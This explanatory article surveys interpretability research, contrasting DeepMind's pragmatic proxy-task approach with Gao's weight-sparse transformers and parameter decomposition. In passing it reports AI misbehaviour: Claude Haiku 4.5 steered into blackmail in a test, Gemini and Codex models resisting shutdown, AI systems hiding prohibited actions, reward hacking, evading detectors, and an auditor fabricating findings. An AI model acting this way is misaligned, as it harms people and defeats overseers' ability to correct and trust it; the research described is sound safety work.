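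The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group would change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and varied the information it received about them. In the table, 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and 1 means it always ranked that feature last. Guessing would average 0.5.

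| What Claude saw about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| That text, and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| That text, and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did little better than guessing with the usual descriptions, which are based on text that activates the feature. Information about connections to later features, which researchers get from tracing circuits, improved its results modestly. The test used only ten groups, chosen because the standard descriptions could not separate their members.

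The same team applied the idea to the test with Kyle. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this test and refuses to blackmail Kyle. Several of its features appeared to represent desperation, but only one connected to later features for acting desperately, while the others connected to features for discussing desperation. Raising the activity of that one feature made the model blackmail him, and raising the others had no effect. An auditor relying on the labels could easily have tested one of the others and concluded that desperation played no part.

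## Explaining small models fully or building methods for large ones

The researchers who used a steering vector to expose misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need to know which heads or neurons made the model suspect it was being tested. Cases like this raise doubts about how much effort researchers should put into explaining models completely. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from that goal. Researchers at OpenAI and Goodfire still pursue it, and have found new ways to explain small models almost weight by weight.

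### Why DeepMind stopped aiming for complete explanations

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, they blame their slow progress on how they measured it, which was by the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error was worth. The team learned far more from using SAEs to detect harmful requests, because they had predicted that SAEs would help on unfamiliar prompts and the prediction was largely wrong.

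The team now begins a project with what they call a North Star, a problem whose solution would help prepare for very capable AI. They then choose a proxy task that they can attempt and score on today's models. If the North Star is catching a model that secretly works against its developers, the proxy task could be finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a test model. Success on a good proxy task would convince the team that they had made progress on the real problem.

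They also try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe, and forcing the model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is". They develop a new method only when the standard ones fail.

The DeepMind team's main example of a simple method that was enough is its investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even when the prompt gave shutting down priority over the task. The DeepMind team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' weights. The simple explanation was right for Gemini but may not apply to every model that behaves this way.

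The new approach still allows some curiosity-driven research. The team recommends that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then look for a task on which their discovery helps. If they find none, they should usually move on. For this kind of exploration, the team advises against toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because it is too easy to study quirks that do not generalise. The team would still accept a project on a small model, but only with a stronger argument for why it matters.

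The team expects methods to carry over to future systems more often than findings do. They think most facts about a model very different from those systems are not directly useful, but studying it can show which methods give correct answers. They valued their work on how models represent whether they know a person or place mainly as evidence that SAEs can discover unexpected things, and less for what it revealed about why models make up facts.

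The team's impression is that a model has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect its performance. Interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the clear structure and has made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to leave the messy part unexplained, or only to put a bound on its effect, but did not claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible.

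Ignoring the messy part of a model could be a mistake if dangerous behaviour depends on it. For example, the original circuit for names in GPT-2 Small reproduced few of the model's errors, so an engineer who understood only that circuit would have understood the model's correct answers better than its mistakes.

### What changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

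One reason was that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. This applies to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide prohibited actions. Developers had to find the causes and explain them to the public.

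Anthropic stated in October 2026 that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. Monitoring models' internals is less mature. The Chinese article *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (Sina, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers it too unreliable to be the main line of defence, though it can catch problems that people miss when they read only a model's outputs.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic works somewhat differently from DeepMind's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that Lindsey's team starts from an interesting question or behaviour, tries many techniques, and uses objective tasks mainly to check the answer at the end. Lindsey is wary of relying on such tasks earlier. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this kind of exploration, but doubts that most researchers could safely copy its approach.

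Anthropic has also kept some basic research, much of it on units larger than heads and neurons. One example is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text into one matrix per layer. In October 2026, a fellowship project at Anthropic improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding those that gave poor results. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and researchers can use it without first identifying any circuits.

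### Whether to start from the parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already argued in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025) that complex systems resist explanation from the bottom up, and that researchers should study high-level representations rather than detailed mechanisms. On this view, someone checking whether a model represents its situation as a test should look for the direction that encodes this, not the neurons that produce it.

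The evaluation-awareness case and the success of linear probes both support them. Work on addition suggests that the best level of description is sometimes between individual neurons and directions. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by doing ordinary addition and then converting the result. This method is much shorter to describe than a list of neurons, but nobody would have found it by looking only for the directions that represent months.

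High-level labels can also mislead, as they did with the features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's researchers told these features apart by tracing their connections to later features. Researchers who study representations may therefore need to do some detailed work to learn which ones affect the model's actions.

The argument from complexity is much stronger against trying to explain a whole model than against studying its parts. A model that is too complicated to explain in full can still contain parts that people can understand, such as induction heads.

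### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) replies to the view that the field should give up on complete explanations. Gao works at OpenAI and previously led the research on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4. The post gives Gao's personal opinion, not the position of OpenAI's team.

Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each run reveals a little, and the programmer can easily piece together a false picture. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Full understanding of a model would help most when several explanations fit its behaviour equally well. For instance, a model that behaves well may only be waiting for a better opportunity.

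Gao also expects very capable AI to look quite different from current models. Developers can judge whether a safety method will survive a change in the model if they know why the method works. Otherwise, it may fail without warning, even if it has worked so far.

Detailed work has often lacked a clear measure of success, but Gao thinks researchers can measure progress well enough. One test is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from a written explanation and check whether the model still performs well. Goodfire's researchers later used a version of this test on one neuron at a time. Another is to check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

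A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense, because no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. An alternative goal would be the ability to answer any particular question given plenty of time, but a perfect answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make it wrong. The commenter had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of backup heads and heads that lower the score of the right answer. The commenter added that if researchers settle for imperfect arguments, it is unclear why anyone should call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

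This is a strong objection to treating full understanding as a goal that research must reach. It is a weaker objection to using full understanding to guide research, since each stricter test that a method passes would make its explanations more trustworthy even if no method ever passed them all. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that it is worth pursuing because success would be very valuable.

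### Models with most of their weights set to zero

The technical basis for Gao's optimism is a new kind of transformer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which gives the model less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

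Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code. They started with an ordinary, or dense, model. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron that could have read 1,000 numbers from the residual stream reads about one on average. The researchers also limited the activations, so that about 1 in 4 is nonzero.

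To measure how easy the models were to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. This is a harder test than the one Wang and colleagues used for the circuit for names, where the averages came from similar sentences and so still contained information those sentences share.

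At the same loss on training text, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The model does this in two steps.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
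2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, which raises the score of the matching mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads, writes or passes through an attention head. Gao's post contrasts such circuits with the one for names, which has 26 whole heads and doesn't explain the MLPs. The comparison is a little unfair, as Gao acknowledges, because Wang and colleagues couldn't change how GPT-2 Small was trained.

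Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and explaining each one took about a day of a researcher's time. Even these explanations cover only part of what the components do. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses just 9. Only some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

In the post, Gao also admitted that randomly picked neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The later *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It reports that people can explain a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in these models, which is not true of dense models.

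### A failure that also appeared in ordinary models

An explanation of a circuit is more convincing if it helps people predict something new. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the total number of tokens. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Long nested lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail.

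This is the best evidence that explanations of weight-sparse models can apply to ordinary, dense models, because the researchers predicted a weakness from the sparse model's circuit and then saw it in dense models. But those dense models were only about as capable as the sparse one, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations would apply to much larger models.

Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. Setting a larger share of the weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But the researchers have so far had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

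They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and every MLP. Runs that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other must produce nearly the same output as the dense model alone. If this works, an engineer could find a circuit in the sparse model and use it to learn what the dense model is doing.

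The results so far are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it may lose information as other sparse autoencoders do. A sparse model much less capable than its partner also cannot reproduce everything the partner does. Gao suggests using bridges to explain only a small part of a large model's behaviour, which would partly avoid this problem.

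In Gao's longer-term plan, researchers would first build an interpretable model as good as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, then use what they learned to build one as good as GPT-2. Patterns that recur in small models might allow more efficient methods for larger ones. If each stage takes years, interpretable models will fall further behind the ones companies release.

### Splitting the weights of an existing model

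Parameter decomposition does not require training a special model. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of an ordinary language model into simple pieces. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders split a model's activations instead, so their features can be hard to relate to the weights that do the computing.

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction and writes another. Braun and colleagues write every weight matrix W as a sum of such pieces:

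W = Σ u(c) · v(c)ᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent c measures how much of the input lies along the direction v(c) and adds that amount of the direction u(c) to the output. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't account for, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Many different sums would give the same W, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It looks for subcomponents of which the model needs as few as possible for any one piece of text. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this estimate g(c). The researchers then weaken the subcomponents and check that the model's output hardly changes:

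W′ = Σ m(c) · u(c) · v(c)ᵀ, with each m(c) anywhere between g(c) and 1

If g(c) is 1, subcomponent c must stay as it is. If g(c) is 0, the researchers may switch it off completely, partly or not at all, and in any combination with the others.

The combinations matter because the effects of removing subcomponents can cancel out. If 20 subcomponents each raise a word's score by 1 and 20 others each lower it by 1, removing all 40 leaves the score unchanged, so they might all look unimportant. Weakening each of the 40 by a random amount would typically change the score by only about 1.8, but removing just the 20 that raise it would lower it by 20. Braun and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging combination as well as trying random ones, and train the decomposition to withstand both.

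The circuit for names shows why this precaution is sensible. It passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, but failed when they searched for the worst sets. In parameter decomposition, researchers use the search for the worst case to help find the pieces, rather than only to check them at the end.

Earlier versions of the method had worked on toy models and on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Braun and colleagues applied their version to an entire language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting into ever narrower versions. The method also works on attention layers, where it found computations spread over several heads. Most sparse dictionaries either handle MLPs and attention separately or don't handle attention.

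The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit worked as they expected. The task is modest, but correctly predicting the effect of an edit is better evidence of understanding than giving a plausible label.

The model in this study is still smaller than GPT-2 Small, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 6,000 times as many weights as the study's model. Braun and colleagues have shown that the method works on a real language model, but they have not shown that it would be practical on a large one. They are also not confident that they chose the best measure of simplicity.

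### When the measure replaces the goal

Researchers who favour detailed work also object to the pragmatic approach. They worry that a team which judges its projects by a score will keep whatever raises the score. Methods for studying a model's internals usually take more work than prompting. If they must also beat prompting on every task, researchers may drop a method they were learning from in favour of one that happens to win. They would then do the extra work without learning much about the internals.

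Natural language autoencoders, for example, can help an auditor find a problem without explaining how the model works. They helped with real audits, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the network that writes the descriptions is itself a black box, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which statement.

The DeepMind team partly anticipated this criticism. A proxy task can test understanding, for example by having researchers predict the effect of changing a component and then check. By that standard, the bracket-counting prediction and the emoticon edit would both count as successes. The team also recommends looking for ways that someone could do well on a proxy task without making progress on the real goal. But the danger remains, because people find it easier to compare benchmark scores than to judge how much a team has understood.

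A commenter on Gao's post raised the separate worry that a model may learn to evade a simple detector once developers act on its results. The commenter hoped that full understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the problem instead. No experiment has yet shown that detailed explanations have this advantage, since nobody has a detailed explanation of a model that deceives.

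Basic research can also have unplanned benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, which process text without standard attention. This shows that people can build on findings about small components, but it is less reassuring for safety because the benefit was a more capable kind of model.

### How far apart the two sides are

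The disagreement is smaller than the names suggest. The DeepMind team thinks some researchers should pursue complete reverse-engineering, though its members disagree about how many. They accept that the most important discoveries may come from research without a definite aim, but they suspect that interpretability already attracts more people who enjoy such research than it needs. They therefore want the next researcher to choose something practical.

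Gao also calls good feedback essential, and his proposed tests of explanations resemble what the DeepMind team calls a proxy task. The two camps also share a tool, Anthropic's attribution graphs. Gao counts them as a form of ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on larger models, and the DeepMind team says anyone who already has trained transcoders should treat the graphs as a standard tool.

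Companies can also do both. The work on parameter decomposition has three main authors, all based at Goodfire, which also builds detectors for immediate use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

The underlying disagreement is about when very capable AI will arrive and what it will be like. The DeepMind team thinks that if it arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current models, so experience with current models will be the most useful preparation. Gao expects larger differences and wants knowledge that will still apply despite them. Both views are guesses, and small-model research only partly supports Gao's, since induction heads recur in much larger models but matter less there for learning from examples.

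Even the DeepMind team would keep some basic research if future systems turned out to be very different. They suggest topics that have stayed relevant across many designs, such as superposition, because it is hard to predict which other findings will last.

### What AI research agents could change

Researchers are scarce, so the choice between detailed and practical work is partly about how to use their time. Agents that can run experiments might make this choice easier. They already describe neurons and annotate attribution graphs at low cost, and Sina reports that Anthropic's agents have begun to locate the components involved in some alignment problems. In a comment on Gao's post, one defender of ambitious work judges current methods by what they could lead to after ten years of work with a great deal of AI labour.

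Detailed work may suit agents because a computer can score much of it. An agent could try thousands of ways to make a circuit smaller or a decomposition more robust, and check each attempt by ablation. Searching for unknown problems is harder to automate because nobody has the right answer to score against. Even for detailed work, the scoring would have to be strict, because an agent that explains circuits could learn to produce explanations that merely sound right. When Rosu and Wang trained an auditor with a poorly chosen reward, it learned to make up alarming findings.

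Even if agents make labour cheaper, weight-sparse models would still be inefficient to run, and training a decomposition of a large model would still take a lot of computing power. Agents also speed up practical work, since they can read transcripts, write test prompts and train probes. They would help detailed work more only if a shortage of people has held it back more than it has held back practical work. If agents also speed up the development of new models, researchers will have less time to extend methods from small models to the ones that matter.

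Automation also changes what it would mean to understand a model, because no person could read the whole of an explanation that agents wrote for a trillion weights. Developers would have to trust the agents. Strict tests would make this trust more reasonable, because a developer can check whether an explanation holds under the worst ablations without reading all of it. But the developer would still have to choose the texts for the tests, and could miss a behaviour that appears only on other texts.
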